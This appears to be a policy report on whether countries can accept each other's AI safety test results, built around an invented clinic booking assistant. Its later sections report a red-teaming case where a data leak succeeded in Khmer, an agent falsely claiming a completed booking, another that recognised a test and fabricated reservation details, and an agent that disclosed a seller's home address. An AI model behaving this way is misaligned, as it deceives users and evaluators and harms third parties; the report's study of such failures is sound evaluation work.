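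Japan's AI Promotion Act, passed in May 2025, mainly encourages AI research and use. The Cabinet Office's text of the Act, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律*, has four chapters, on general provisions, basic measures, a national AI plan and a strategy headquarters. It has no chapter on certification or penalties.

China has the most specific test. Its 2023 interim measures on generative AI require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for any service offered to the public that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In February 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee published a technical document with pass marks for those assessments. Assessors sample at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The service must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. A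 national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

Another laboratory could reproduce figures like these, but they would be of little use to the booking company. The Chinese questions cover political content as well as discrimination and privacy, and the Singapore firm did not test for political content. Under the 2024 document, providers building on another company's model also had to use one already filed with the Chinese authorities. If the American developer had not filed its model, the assistant would have failed regardless of its scores.

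Of the seven countries, Vietnam comes closest to requiring third-party assessment. Its AI law, which the National Assembly passed in December 2025 and which took effect in March 2026, requires providers to have high-risk systems assessed before use. Systems on an official list need a certificate from a recognised body, so Vietnam has the most immediate use for a rule on foreign certifiers.

Australia's National AI Plan of December 2025 relied on existing laws and sector regulators instead of a general AI statute, and India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 took a similar approach. The Australian hospital network's own tender therefore determines what a test must show. Almost any report will do if the network asks for "evidence of safety", but if it asks how many urgent messages the assistant misses, it can find the answer in the Singapore report.

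### Korea's duties and its voluntary certificate

Korea's AI Basic Act and its implementing decree took effect on 22 January 2026. The science ministry is generally deferring investigations and fines for at least a year, except in serious cases such as loss of life, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters. Being based abroad would not exempt the Singapore company, because the Act covers conduct in other countries that affects users in Korea, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*.

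The company would first have to decide whether its assistant is "high-impact". In CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), the term covers AI that may significantly affect life, safety or basic rights and that works in one of several listed areas, including the provision and use of health care. A tool that only moved appointments would be a doubtful case, but the assistant also helps determine whether a message about chest pain reaches a nurse, so it is a much stronger candidate. If unsure, the company can ask the ministry. ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, reports in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) that the draft decree gave officials 30 days to reply, with extensions for complex cases.

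A provider of high-impact AI needs a risk management plan, a plan for explaining results, measures to protect users, human supervision and records of all this. The Singapore report would help with the risk plan, but its scores would not fulfil any of these duties. Vietnam's Ministry of Justice, in *The Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence of the Republic of Korea* (2025), notes that equivalent measures taken under other laws count as compliance. It is unclear whether measures taken under a foreign law could qualify.

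Article 30 covers certification. The same summary says that high-impact providers must make efforts to obtain verification or certification before launch and that state agencies must give priority to products that have it. The Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) translates the article's title in the amended Act as "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness". "Support" is accurate because the government helps with guidelines, equipment and training but doesn't require companies to get a certificate. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* also mentions support for "self-verification", which is not done by a third party.

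Park (2026), in *Challenges in Korea's AI Framework Act*, reports that the Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, asked the Korean government in October 2025 to keep outside certification voluntary. Korean civic groups strongly preferred an approach closer to Europe's. If a later amendment adopted that approach, a certificate that now helps a company win public contracts could become a condition of sale, and the treatment of foreign certificates would matter much more.

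For now the incentive comes from public purchasing, where the law gives preference on three grounds. Article 30 favours verified or certified products. Article 35 favours high-impact products whose provider has assessed their effects on basic rights, and the draft decree allowed the provider to do this in-house. An amended Article 16 favours AI products in general. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), a law firm's note on a draft decree due to take effect on 21 July 2026, explains that under Article 16 an industry association would confirm that a product uses AI. The booking assistant could easily get that confirmation while missing 60 urgent messages in 200. Its supplier could then truthfully tell a foreign hospital that the product was "officially confirmed in Korea", even though the confirmation did not cover safety.

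TTA runs a certification scheme for trustworthy AI called CAT. DigitalToday reports that TTA awarded the scheme's first certificate for AI governance to the Gyeonggi provincial government. TTA used ISO/IEC 38507, a standard on how organisations govern their use of AI, and examined decision-making, data use, culture, compliance and risk management. The certificate covers an organisation, much like the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. A buyer who sees the CAT mark therefore has to check its category before comparing it with a test of a chatbot.

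Even where the Korean and European laws use similar words, they may protect different people. Park points out that the Korean duties on user protection and disclosure protect users, whereas the EU Act generally protects anyone the system affects. In Korea, only the impact assessment covers affected people who are not users. A tester working from the Korean list of user-protection measures might therefore never check whether a patient who booked by telephone lost her appointment to someone using the assistant. Park has campaigned to amend the Korean Act, but readers can accept this distinction without accepting the proposed amendments.

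### Europe's terms for foreign assessors

The EU's AI Act contains a legal model for accepting foreign assessors without accepting foreign rules. Under Article 39, a body established outside the EU may do the work of a "notified body", an assessor that an EU government has designated, if the EU has an agreement with the body's home country. The foreign body must meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. The products it assesses must still meet the EU's requirements.

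The preamble gives the policy behind the article. The European Commission's *Recital 127* refers to the EU's commitments under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers and favours recognising results from competent bodies wherever they are established. It also says the Commission should "actively explore" international instruments for this purpose and pursue mutual recognition agreements. A recital explains a law but does not itself create a duty. No such agreement for AI is known with any country in the region.

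If Singapore signed a mutual recognition agreement with the EU, a Singaporean body could examine a product against the EU AI Act and issue a certificate valid in Europe. A finding that the product met AI Verify, Singapore's own testing framework, would not be enough. For smart devices, by contrast, Singapore and Korea accept certain levels of each other's cybersecurity labels.

The model also covers less than it appears to, because the EU requires an outside assessor for only some high-risk systems. The routes below follow *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* by Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), who work at Germany's accreditation body but write in a personal capacity.

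| Type of system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometrics, if the provider fully applies harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometrics otherwise | A notified body, with some exceptions for police and border authorities |
| Other listed uses, such as education, employment and law enforcement | The provider itself |
| AI in products such as machinery, toys and medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires |
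| AI in vehicles | Nobody yet, under the AI Act |

*Korea's New AI Law* (Lee-Makiyama, Parc and Lozano) contrasts Korea, which requires no third-party assessment, with a European system that it calls a licensing regime in practice. The difference appears smaller in the table. An EU provider of recruitment software assesses its own product, and a Korean provider may do the same. But the EU provider must assess its product against far more detailed requirements and risks much larger fines.

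The booking assistant might or might not need outside assessment. The EU's list of high-risk uses includes emergency patient triage, and a regulator might decide that sorting urgent messages from routine ones is a form of it. The company would then do its own assessment without a notified body, so Article 39 would be irrelevant. If the assistant counted as a medical device that needs outside assessment, a notified body would have to examine it, and an agreement under Article 39 might help.

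Jacobs and colleagues criticise this reliance on product law. AI in a regulated product becomes high-risk by that route only if the law covering the product requires third-party assessment, and legislators wrote those laws with other dangers in mind. Two countries could therefore agree on what makes a chatbot dangerous and still require third-party assessment for different products.

*EU AI Act가 WTO TBT 협정의 이행에 제기하는 법적 도전과 과제* (고, 2026), by a Korean trade ministry official writing in a personal capacity, lists the EU's substantive requirements for high-risk systems. Comparing these requirements with the Singapore report shows how far the 600 conversations would address them.

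| EU requirement | What the Singapore report offers |
|---|---|
| Risk management throughout the system's life | Results for three risks, but nothing on how the company manages them |
| Suitable training and test data | Nothing on how the American developer trained the model |
| Technical documentation | The version, settings and scoring method |
| Automatic logs | Nothing |
| Clear instructions for the organisation using it | Nothing |
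| Effective human oversight | Evidence that 97% of urgent messages reach staff, but not that staff can overrule the assistant |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Pass rates for three tasks and one leaked booking |

The report helps substantially with the last requirement and partly with three others. A notified body may demand more tests or run its own, and it gets full access to the training, validation and test data. The booking company rents its model, so it may be unable to provide that access.

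The dates for the EU AI Act's high-risk requirements have changed. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its original timetable applied most of these requirements from August 2026 and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027. White & Case notes that the Digital Omnibus on AI amended the Act in 2026. The Commission's November 2025 proposal for that amendment would have postponed the two sets of requirements to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest. The journal accepted the article by Jacobs and colleagues in March 2026, so the amendment may have changed some of the routes they describe. A company preparing for Europe needs to work from the amended text.

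### Must the rules match first?

Many officials would say that recognition has to wait until countries agree on their requirements. A good argument for this is that each test is designed to answer a particular question. If Korea needs to know something that a Singapore firm's test didn't cover, trusting the firm won't provide the answer. The history of the Common Criteria also supports waiting, since governments kept deeper recognition for security certificates only where they had agreed on a shared profile of requirements.

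고 adds a reason to think that agreement on AI will be especially slow. Traditional technical standards limit physical quantities such as voltage or leakage current, but many AI risks, including bias and invasion of privacy, depend on values that differ between countries. The EU requires the standards supporting its AI Act to be consistent with European values and fundamental rights. In 2022 China objected at the WTO that the draft Act's requirement for data "free of errors and complete" was unrealistic for machine learning. The final text requires this only "to the best extent possible", a phrase two countries could argue about for years.

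However, countries can share a measurement without agreeing on what result is acceptable. Under the OECD's chemicals system, regulators have accepted the same data and drawn their own conclusions since 1981. ITIF recommends a similar division of work within Korea, where each ministry would set measurable outcomes for AI in its sector and the national measurement institute, KRISS, would design the tests. If one country can separate these two jobs, a laboratory in another country could in principle do the measuring.

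For this to work, the laboratory has to report more than a pass or a single score. Suppose the booking assistant gives every message an urgency rating, and the company can choose how high the rating must be before the assistant alerts staff. The Singapore firm sends it 200 urgent and 200 routine messages and calculates the results at three settings of this threshold. These figures are invented.

| Setting | Urgent messages passed to staff | Routine messages passed to staff by mistake |
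|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | 95% | 3% |
| Standard | 97% | 6% |
| Cautious | 99% | 18% |

Singapore might require at least 95% in the first column and allow up to 10% false alarms, so the company could sell the assistant there at the relaxed or standard setting. Korea might insist on 98% and accept the extra work for nurses, which leaves only the cautious setting. An Australian hospital short of staff might want at least 95% with no more than 5% false alarms and choose the relaxed setting. One round of testing would support all three decisions, because the firm can send the messages once and apply each setting to the same ratings afterwards. A certificate for the standard setting alone would have been no use in Korea or at the Australian hospital.

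Disagreements about definitions are harder to resolve, but laboratories can often avoid them by recording simpler facts. The firm counted 8 replies in 200 as medical advice. Suppose another 25 told patients whether to fast before an appointment, which Singapore treats as administrative information and Australia, in this invented case, treats as medical advice. If the firm reports only "8 of 200", the Australian hospital gets a figure that is too low by its own definition. If the firm reports how many replies named a medicine, gave a dose or told someone whether to fast, the hospital can add up the categories it counts as medical advice and get 33.

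Nor does a country need to share all of another's questions for recognition to save money. Take the earlier illustration, in which a full test costs S$60,000 and checking a foreign report costs S$5,000. Assume that S$10,000 of the full cost goes on connecting to the assistant and setting up, which a tester in Korea would have to repeat even for a small supplement. If the Singapore test already covers a share *o* of what Korea wants to know, and all questions cost about the same to test, then using the Singapore result saves

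*o* × (S$60,000 − S$10,000) − S$5,000.

At an overlap of 90%, the saving is S$40,000, which matches the earlier assumption of a S$15,000 supplement. It falls to S$20,000 at 50% and to zero at 10%. On these figures, Korea would gain from using the Singapore result even if the test left out most of what Korea wanted to know. The true break-even point is probably higher, because negotiating an arrangement costs money and the questions that countries share may be the cheaper ones to test.

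Sharing measurements has a more serious limit where a law requires documents instead of results. Korea requires a risk management plan but attaches no score to it, so a foreign laboratory has nothing to measure. The Singapore firm can tell a Korean official that the assistant passes on 97% of urgent messages, but the official has no known legal threshold to compare that with. ITIF objects to such duties for a different reason, arguing that companies can complete the paperwork without making their systems any safer. Its proposal for measurable outcomes would also make foreign test results much easier to use.

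## Where a valid test stops being valid

Even if Korea set a pass mark for urgent messages, and the Singapore firm measured exactly what the Korean rule required, the result could still mislead a hospital in Seoul. The firm tested the booking assistant in English and Mandarin, on a Singapore clinic's calendar, during a few weeks of one year. The fourth premise is that the result holds for the version Korean clinics will run and the patients who will write to it. It may not hold, either because the place is different or because time has passed.

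### Two models in ten languages

Governments have tested whether a model's safeguards hold from one language to another through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose members also ran the exercises on mathematics and agents. The Network released the first results on 10 February 2025 in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise in full.

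The institutes tested two openly released models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They started with 699 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking. Translation produced more than 6,000 new prompts, though some languages had only part of the set. Singapore's institute ran the tests in all ten languages. A third language model marked each answer as acceptable or not, and people who knew the language then checked the marks.

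Human graders judged an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable, and 73.7% of the other's. Most languages scored below English, by up to 10% to 15%. Jailbreaking was the weakest category. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts. On privacy, however, English scored lower than other languages, trailing the best of them by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other. A Korean authority therefore couldn't convert an English score into a Korean one by subtracting a fixed number of points.

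These scores are out of date because developers replaced both models long ago. They also came from a single run in each language, and different people marked different languages. Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the answers, so differences in marking would explain a smaller share.

The findings about automated grading are more likely to last. The model's grades differed from human grades on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages.

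| Language | Answers on which the automated grader and people disagreed |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |

The grader's most common error was to accept an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful help anyway. At the Korean error rate of 6.7%, an unchecked grader could misjudge about 13 replies in 200 conversations. That is more than the whole finding contains, since the Singapore firm counted only 8 replies as medical advice. Korea's AI safety institute (Korea AISI) lists subjective scoring, imperfect translation and the limits of automated grading among the results of the exercise.

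Two places can also share a language and still need different tests. The Canadian institute translated its prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers in the context of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. As a result, some prompts meant to provoke a violation could no longer do so. One concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, whose Canadian copyright had expired at the start of 2016, so helping to copy the poem would not have been a violation there.

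### Biases a foreign tester may not look for

According to GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives*, Singapore released a second set of results on the same day in February 2025, at a summit in Paris. The results came from a red-teaming exercise that the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the country's media and technology regulator, held in November and December 2024. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* reports that 54 specialists in linguistics, sociology and culture from nine Asian countries took part in person, and more than 300 people joined online. Participants looked for stereotypes in four models: SEA-LION, Claude 3.5, Aya and Llama 3.1. Newer models have replaced these four as well.

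The organisers told participants to write as ordinary users, not as attackers. In half a day they still collected 1,335 biased answers, 86.1% of them after a single message. Flattering questions, such as which Korean province has the prettiest people, worked particularly well. Regional languages accounted for 69.4% of the successes and English for 30.6%. These shares depend on how many attempts people made in each language and how well they wrote in it, so they aren't failure rates.

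Before the exercise, experts from each country named the kinds of bias that concerned them most. The choices from four countries show how well a bias test designed for one country might work in another.

| Country | Main concerns |
|---|---|
| Singapore | Race or ethnicity, religion, socio-economic status |
| Malaysia | Race or ethnicity, religion, socio-economic status |
| Japan | Gender, race or ethnicity, socio-economic status |
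| Korea | Gender, geography, physical appearance |

A bias test written around Singapore's concerns would suit Malaysia well and cover two of Japan's three concerns, but it would miss all of Korea's. A Korean tester might check whether the booking assistant gives a message in a regional dialect the same appointment as one in standard Korean, which a tester in Singapore would have little reason to think of.

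### What carries over to Korea

Of the three findings in the Singapore report, the one about leaked bookings seemed easiest for other countries to accept. They can use the same definition of a leak, but the measured rate may not hold there.

In 2026 IMDA devoted its red-teaming challenge to data leaks. More than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries, including Korea, tried to extract protected information from simulated applications, in English and in their own languages. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes one application that resisted a participant's attempts in English for 1.09 hours, through 58 techniques. In Khmer, the same application revealed the protected information immediately when asked whether it knew any special words. IMDA suggests that the application didn't recognise "special words" as another name for protected information because its training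 data contained less Khmer.

This is a single example, and models are trained on far more Korean than Khmer, so the gap for Korean would probably be smaller. The full challenge report has since come out, and a summary published alongside Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists inadequate multilingual protections and inconsistent security among its main points.

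A Korean authority could sort the Singapore evidence like this.

| Evidence from Singapore | Use in Korea | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks caused by a faulty calendar connection | Accept, if Korean clinics use the same calendar software | The fault is in the code, whatever language the patient writes |
| Leaks to someone who coaxes the assistant | Retest | Safeguards may be weaker in Korean |
| Urgent messages passed to staff | Retest | Korean patients describe symptoms differently |
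| Refusals to give medical advice | Retest | Jailbreaking succeeded more often outside English |
| Accuracy of the automated grader | Check again with Korean speakers | Graders make different errors in different languages |
| Politeness and forms of address | Test for the first time | English messages can't reveal a mistake in Korean honorifics |

The row on urgent messages matters most to patients. A Korean patient may write that her chest feels *dapdap-hada*, a word for tightness that people also use for frustration. A nurse would ask which she meant. An assistant that learned the distinction from English might treat a possible heart attack as a complaint about the waiting time. Simpler local details are just as serious. An assistant that correctly tells patients in Singapore to call 995 for an ambulance would be wrong in Seoul, where the number is 119, and in Sydney, where it is 000.

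Language is less of a problem for the Australian hospital network, but its setting is different. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* notes that people tolerate less error in a clinical application than in a customer-service chatbot. Even if the miss rate stayed at 3%, a large hospital that receives 4,000 urgent messages a year would miss 120, while a clinic that receives 500 would miss 15. The hospital might also have patients with more serious conditions, whose messages the Singapore firm did not include in its test.

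### A common core and a local supplement

Countries could therefore share one set of tests and add their own where conditions differ. For the booking assistant, the shared tests would cover the calendar connection, the assistant's access rights and the alert sent to a nurse's phone. A supplement would test the assistant on Korean conversations.

IMDA organised its 2024 challenge in a similar way. Every country followed the same four stages (defining the risk, designing the challenge, annotating the answers and analysing the results), but local experts decided what counted as a harmful stereotype. IMDA wanted a consistent method so that countries could "test as a global community and rely on each other's results".

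Singapore's Starter Kit for testing chatbots and similar applications could provide the list of topics for the core. The AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library* lists the kit's five risks as inaccuracy, bias in decisions, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. Each has a local part. For example, testers in any country can compare the assistant's answers with the clinic's list of services, but only a Korean list will contain the Korean rules for fasting before a scan.

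Translating the Singapore firm's messages would be a poor way to write the supplement. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, warns that translated tests drift in meaning and can miss harms that have no English counterpart. It recommends having native speakers write the test items and checking the automated grader separately in each language. The paper is about weapons and cyberattacks, but the advice applies equally to clinics. It also recommends testing the model and the finished product separately, because weak protection outside English may come from the model, the filters around it or both. If the assistant gave too much medical advice in Korean, the booking company would need to know whether to replace its filter or complain to the American developer.

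The length of the supplement depends on how small a drop in performance the Korean authority needs to detect. Suppose testers send 100 urgent messages in Korean and order a full Korean test if the assistant misses seven or more. If the assistant's miss rate is 3%, as it was in Singapore, chance alone will trigger the full test about 3% of the time. If its miss rate in Korean is 10%, the full test will be triggered about 88% of the time. But if the miss rate is 6%, the full test will not be triggered about 60% of the time, so an authority that needs to detect a three-point change needs a longer supplement.

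Australian hospitals can't test in every language their patients speak. The Frontier Model Forum suggests full testing for a few priority languages, basic testing for more and a minimum safety check for the rest. The hospital network might test the assistant fully in English and more briefly in Mandarin, Arabic and Vietnamese. For other languages, it could check only that the assistant hands the patient to a person when it doesn't understand. The Network's ten languages and the 14 countries in IMDA's 2026 challenge included none from the Pacific islands, so a buyer in Samoa or Fiji would have less evidence to rely on.

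Trade officials have good reason to be wary of supplements. A government that wanted to protect its own software companies could accept the common core and then require a test of 5,000 local conversations that only a laboratory in its capital may run. The requirement would look like a way to keep patients safe. WTO rules against unnecessarily strict assessment offer some protection, if they apply to the assistant, but a foreign company would struggle to show that 5,000 conversations were too many when nobody knows the right number.

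How the supplement works can help tell the two apart. A genuine supplement identifies the local difference it addresses, applies equally to domestic products and can be run by any competent laboratory with Korean-speaking staff. The authority can also publish how often the supplement changed a decision. If it changed none of the first 60 decisions, the true share it would change is probably below 5%, and the authority should shorten the supplement or explain why rare failures justify its cost.

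Refusing supplements altogether would be worse, since there is fairly strong evidence that safeguards vary by language. But a carelessly designed supplement can also do harm. Teo (2026), in *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level*, warned that badly targeted requirements can give citizens a false promise of protection. A hundred machine-translated messages would satisfy a rule requiring "testing in Korean" without showing how the assistant responds to Korean patients.

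### Changes that end a result's life

In the same remarks, Teo compared the assurance that AI users should have with IKEA's promise about a couch that has survived perhaps 25,000 jumps. A couch is still the one IKEA tested after it is sold, but the booking assistant can change overnight even if nobody at the hospital alters it.

The most obvious change is a new version of the American developer's model, which could affect all three findings. Changes by the booking company can matter as much. Adding "be brief" to the assistant's instructions may cause it to drop a question about how long the pain has lasted. Letting the assistant send text messages creates a new way for a booking to reach the wrong person. New access to data can make an old failure more harmful even if it happens no more often. With access to medical records, the assistant might still leak something in 1 conversation out of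 200, but it could now reveal a diagnosis instead of an appointment time.

AI TAP excludes later changes, so the buyer bears this risk. That is fair to the testing firms, which can't answer for software they have never seen. In late 2026, leading developers were bringing out new models within weeks of one another, which makes the exclusion matter more than it would for a product that changed every five years. If the American developer replaced its model every eight weeks, the booking company switched at once and a full test took six weeks, the test report would be current for only two weeks in every eight.

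The company could stay on the old model for as long as the developer offers it. That would keep the test result relevant, but patients might have to wait for a better model or for a fix to a known weakness.

### Versions, retests and expiry dates

A usable scheme has to start with an exact record of what the firm tested. The name "booking assistant, version 3" isn't enough. Besides the details that any good test report discloses, the record should list the tools' permissions, the data sources and the threshold for alerting staff. The company can compute a digital fingerprint of its own files, a short code that changes if any file changes. It can't do this for a model it rents, so it depends on the developer's version label. To catch unannounced changes, it could send the model the same 50 messages every week and check whether the answers change.

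The next step is to agree which changes require which tests. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) recommends using the original evaluation to prepare for later monitoring, by building regression sets and deciding how often to reassess the system. A regression set consists of test cases that testers rerun after a change to check whether it broke anything that used to work. For the booking assistant, the triggers for retesting might look like this:

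| Change | Minimum retest |
|---|---|
| New version of the rented model | All 600 conversations and the Korean supplement |
| New wording in the instructions | A regression set from all three risks, in every supported language |
| New tool, or wider permissions for an old one | Leak tests, plus new tests of what the tool can do |
| Access to new data | Leak tests written for those data |
| New alert threshold | Urgent and routine messages |
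| New language | A supplement in that language |

A rerun on a new version costs much less than a first test because the firm has already written the conversations and connected to the system. Suppose the company releases four versions a year, and a full round for Singapore, Korea and Australia costs S$100,000, as in the earlier example. Four full rounds would cost S$400,000. If one version needed the full round and the other three needed only a partial retest at S$15,000 each, the total would be S$145,000. This would require Korea and Australia to accept the partial retests as well as the original report.

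The firm should compare individual messages as well as totals. A new version that passes 195 urgent messages instead of 194 looks slightly better, but it may have fixed four old misses and introduced three new ones. If one of the new misses is a message from a patient who can't breathe, the hospital will want to know. Singapore AISI suggests treating some failures as unacceptable whatever the overall score, and fixing them and testing again before release.

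It also suggests comparing a new version with previous ones where no absolute threshold exists. That works for a single update but can hide a slow decline. If each of ten updates lowers the pass rate by half a percentage point, no single drop looks alarming, yet the rate falls from 97% to 92%. The company should therefore also compare every new version with the version in the original report.

An expiry date accounts for changes that the triggers miss. Patients may start writing to the assistant differently, attackers may share new tricks, and test messages may leak into training data. The Frontier Model Forum treats evaluations as becoming less useful over time and calls for scheduled updates and protected test sets. AI TAP's 12-month term could serve as an upper limit for a product result, but separate dates for each finding would be better. A jailbreaking result might stay valid for three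 or four months, because attackers keep inventing new methods, while a check of the calendar code could stay valid until somebody changed the code.

If every change suspended recognition, the company might put off an urgent security fix to keep its Korean approval. The scheme should let the company install such a fix immediately, tell the foreign authorities and complete the retest within, say, two weeks.

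Monitoring shows whether the test result still matches what happens in real use, but the most serious failures are hard to find. Suppose the clinic with 500 urgent messages a year receives 10,000 messages in all. The 15 urgent messages that the assistant misses are among roughly 9,000 that it treated as routine, or about 1 in 600. A nurse who reread 200 routine messages a month would find a miss about once every three months, far too rarely to notice that the rate had doubled. The clinic could search more efficiently by starting with patients who wrote to the assistant and then telephoned the clinic or went to an emergency department within a day, and checking what the assistant had done with their messages.

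### Agents

Both limits are stricter for agents, because an agent's behaviour also depends on tools that other companies can change. Singapore AISI recommends a test environment that reproduces the tools, the filters and the way outside services connect to the system. If Korean clinics use different calendar software, the Singapore firm hasn't tested the combination of agent and calendar that Korean patients will use. If the calendar supplier then updates its software, that combination changes again, even though the booking company hasn't changed anything.

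Some agents also remember earlier conversations, so two clinics could install the same version on the same day and have assistants that behave differently six months later. Singapore AISI advises testers to reproduce memory and past interactions where they may influence the system. A firm could run its test conversations on both a fresh assistant and one with several months of simulated use.

Small changes in reliability add up over a long task. In the joint test of agents by Singapore and Korea, some scenarios took around 60 turns on average. If each turn succeeds independently and the agent can't recover from a mistake, an agent that is 99.5% reliable per turn completes a 60-turn task 74% of the time. If a new model version lowers that reliability to 99%, the agent completes the task only 55% of the time. Real agents do correct some of their mistakes, so the actual drop would probably be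 smaller, but a change too small to notice in a chatbot could matter a great deal in an agent.

An agent can also report success when it has failed. Baek and colleagues describe one that was booking a flight. It clicked the payment button and claimed to see a message that the payment had gone through, but the browser still showed the payment page. It then added two "confirmed" flights to a real calendar and told the user that the booking was complete. If the clinic assistant did something similar, a patient would arrive for an appointment that didn't exist, and a tester who had read only the conversation would have given the assistant full marks.

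Singapore's testing guide for agents, published in October 2026, includes checks on which tools an agent used, what information it accessed, what it decided along the way and whether it kept within its permissions, according to *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026). Chee also describes a case in which Meta's Muse agent gave a buyer the home address of a Facebook Marketplace seller in Canada and arranged a visit without the seller's knowledge. A test that checked only whether the agent had arranged the sale would have counted this as a success.

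According to AsiaOne, the guide has four steps: identify the risks, design the tests, analyse the results and logs, and keep monitoring and retesting. IMDA plans to update the guide as practice improves, so a report should also state which edition the tester used.

Testers can make their results last longer by scoring the outcome when an agent can reach it in more than one way. Singapore AISI points out that an agent with a fixed workflow should follow the exact sequence of steps, but a more flexible agent may reach the right result by another route. After a model update, the booking assistant might check the calendar before asking for the patient's name. A test that required the old order would fail it even if the booking was correct. If the test instead checks that the right patient has the right slot and nobody else has lost one, testers can use it unchanged on the next version and in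 Korea.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which would weaken any result, even a recent or local one. Baek and colleagues rarely found explicit signs of this, and only in the flight-booking scenario. When the booking site failed to open, one agent said that it was in a test environment and invented the reservation details. With a real customer, it might have said that the site was down. A realistic test environment reduces this risk but can't remove it, so the Seoul hospitals should compare the assistant's logs from its first month of real use with the logs from the test.

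## Why one authority would trust another, and what breaks that trust

The fifth premise of the argument for recognition is that somebody will find out and act if the tester or the product fails. Suppose Korea accepts the Singapore report on the booking assistant, and six months later the testing firm finds a bug in its scoring code. The assistant had passed 184 of the 200 urgent messages to staff, not the 194 the firm reported. Finding the bug helps patients in Seoul only if the firm admits the mistake, the authorities in Singapore take it seriously and somebody tells Korea.

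A Korean official might reasonably trust some of the people involved and not others.

| What Korea has to trust | How it could fail | What Korea could check |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's skill | Nobody at the firm notices the bug | How the firm does on a chatbot with known faults |
| The firm's independence | The firm notices, but fears losing the booking company as a client | Who chose the firm, and how much it earns from that client |
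| The Singapore government's motives | Officials play down the error to protect a local industry | Whether they have ever ruled against a local firm |
| Singapore's readiness to report bad news | Singapore corrects the record at home, but nobody writes to Seoul | How quickly earlier notices arrived |

Governments openly say they want their testing industries to grow. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) values the British market for AI assurance (testing, auditing and similar services) at about £1 billion in 2024 and says it could pass £18.8 billion by 2035. Teo calls safety a vital part of Singapore's "value proposition" as an AI hub. A government with an industry to promote has a reason to be strict, because one scandal would hurt every firm in the country. It also has a reason to be lenient with a firm that employs local people and has made one mistake.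 Korea can't tell from a strategy document which reason will matter more. A published decision to withdraw a local firm's accreditation would be much better evidence, but Singapore's programme for AI testers is still very new.

### When the tested company pays the tester

The booking company chose the testing firm, pays its fee and can hire a different one next year. The firm can keep its client happy without falsifying anything. It can write slightly plainer test messages about chest pain, interpret a vague reply in the assistant's favour, or stop attacking the filter a day early. An assessor would probably find each of these choices defensible.

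Pollution auditing offers good evidence that this arrangement distorts results. From 2009 to 2011, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. For some factories, the regulator instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings repeated. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. The experiment changed several rules at once, so nobody can tell which mattered most. A smokestack reading is also easier to check than a red-teaming result.

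The British roadmap doesn't change who chooses the tester or who pays. The government considered certifying individual professionals, certifying the processes they use and accrediting their firms. It started with individuals because it thought the market was too immature for the other two, and it asked a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics. A code could help an employee refuse a client's improper request, but the employee's firm would still depend on the client's fee. Singapore went ahead with accrediting firms. Britain's caution has some basis, since the roadmap warns that certifying a process may imply a consensus that doesn't exist yet.

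The Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, sets out their view in a report on third-party assessment of the most advanced models. Developers bring in assessors at the times and depths they expect to be most informative, and give them the minimum information necessary. They have good reason to be careful, since a leak of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) could be disastrous. But the company being examined then decides when the examination happens, how deep it goes and what the examiner sees. The report also lists sustainable funding for assessors among the problems still to solve.

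The Forum also uses the term "third-party" more loosely than ISO and IEC do. It applies the term to outside specialists who design tests for a developer's internal use, and says a developer's own staff can take part in open-ended assessments if they are independent enough of the teams running the internal tests. ISO and IEC would normally count both groups as first parties. If a developer's safety report mentions external assessment, a Korean authority should therefore ask who chose the methods and whether the assessor could publish a bad result without permission.

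Several remedies could reduce the conflict of interest, and each has a drawback.

| Remedy | What would change for the Singapore firm | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Its report would state the fee and any other work for the client | Readers learn of the conflict, but it remains |
| Rotation | The booking company would have to change testers every few years | Few firms exist, and a new one has to learn the system |
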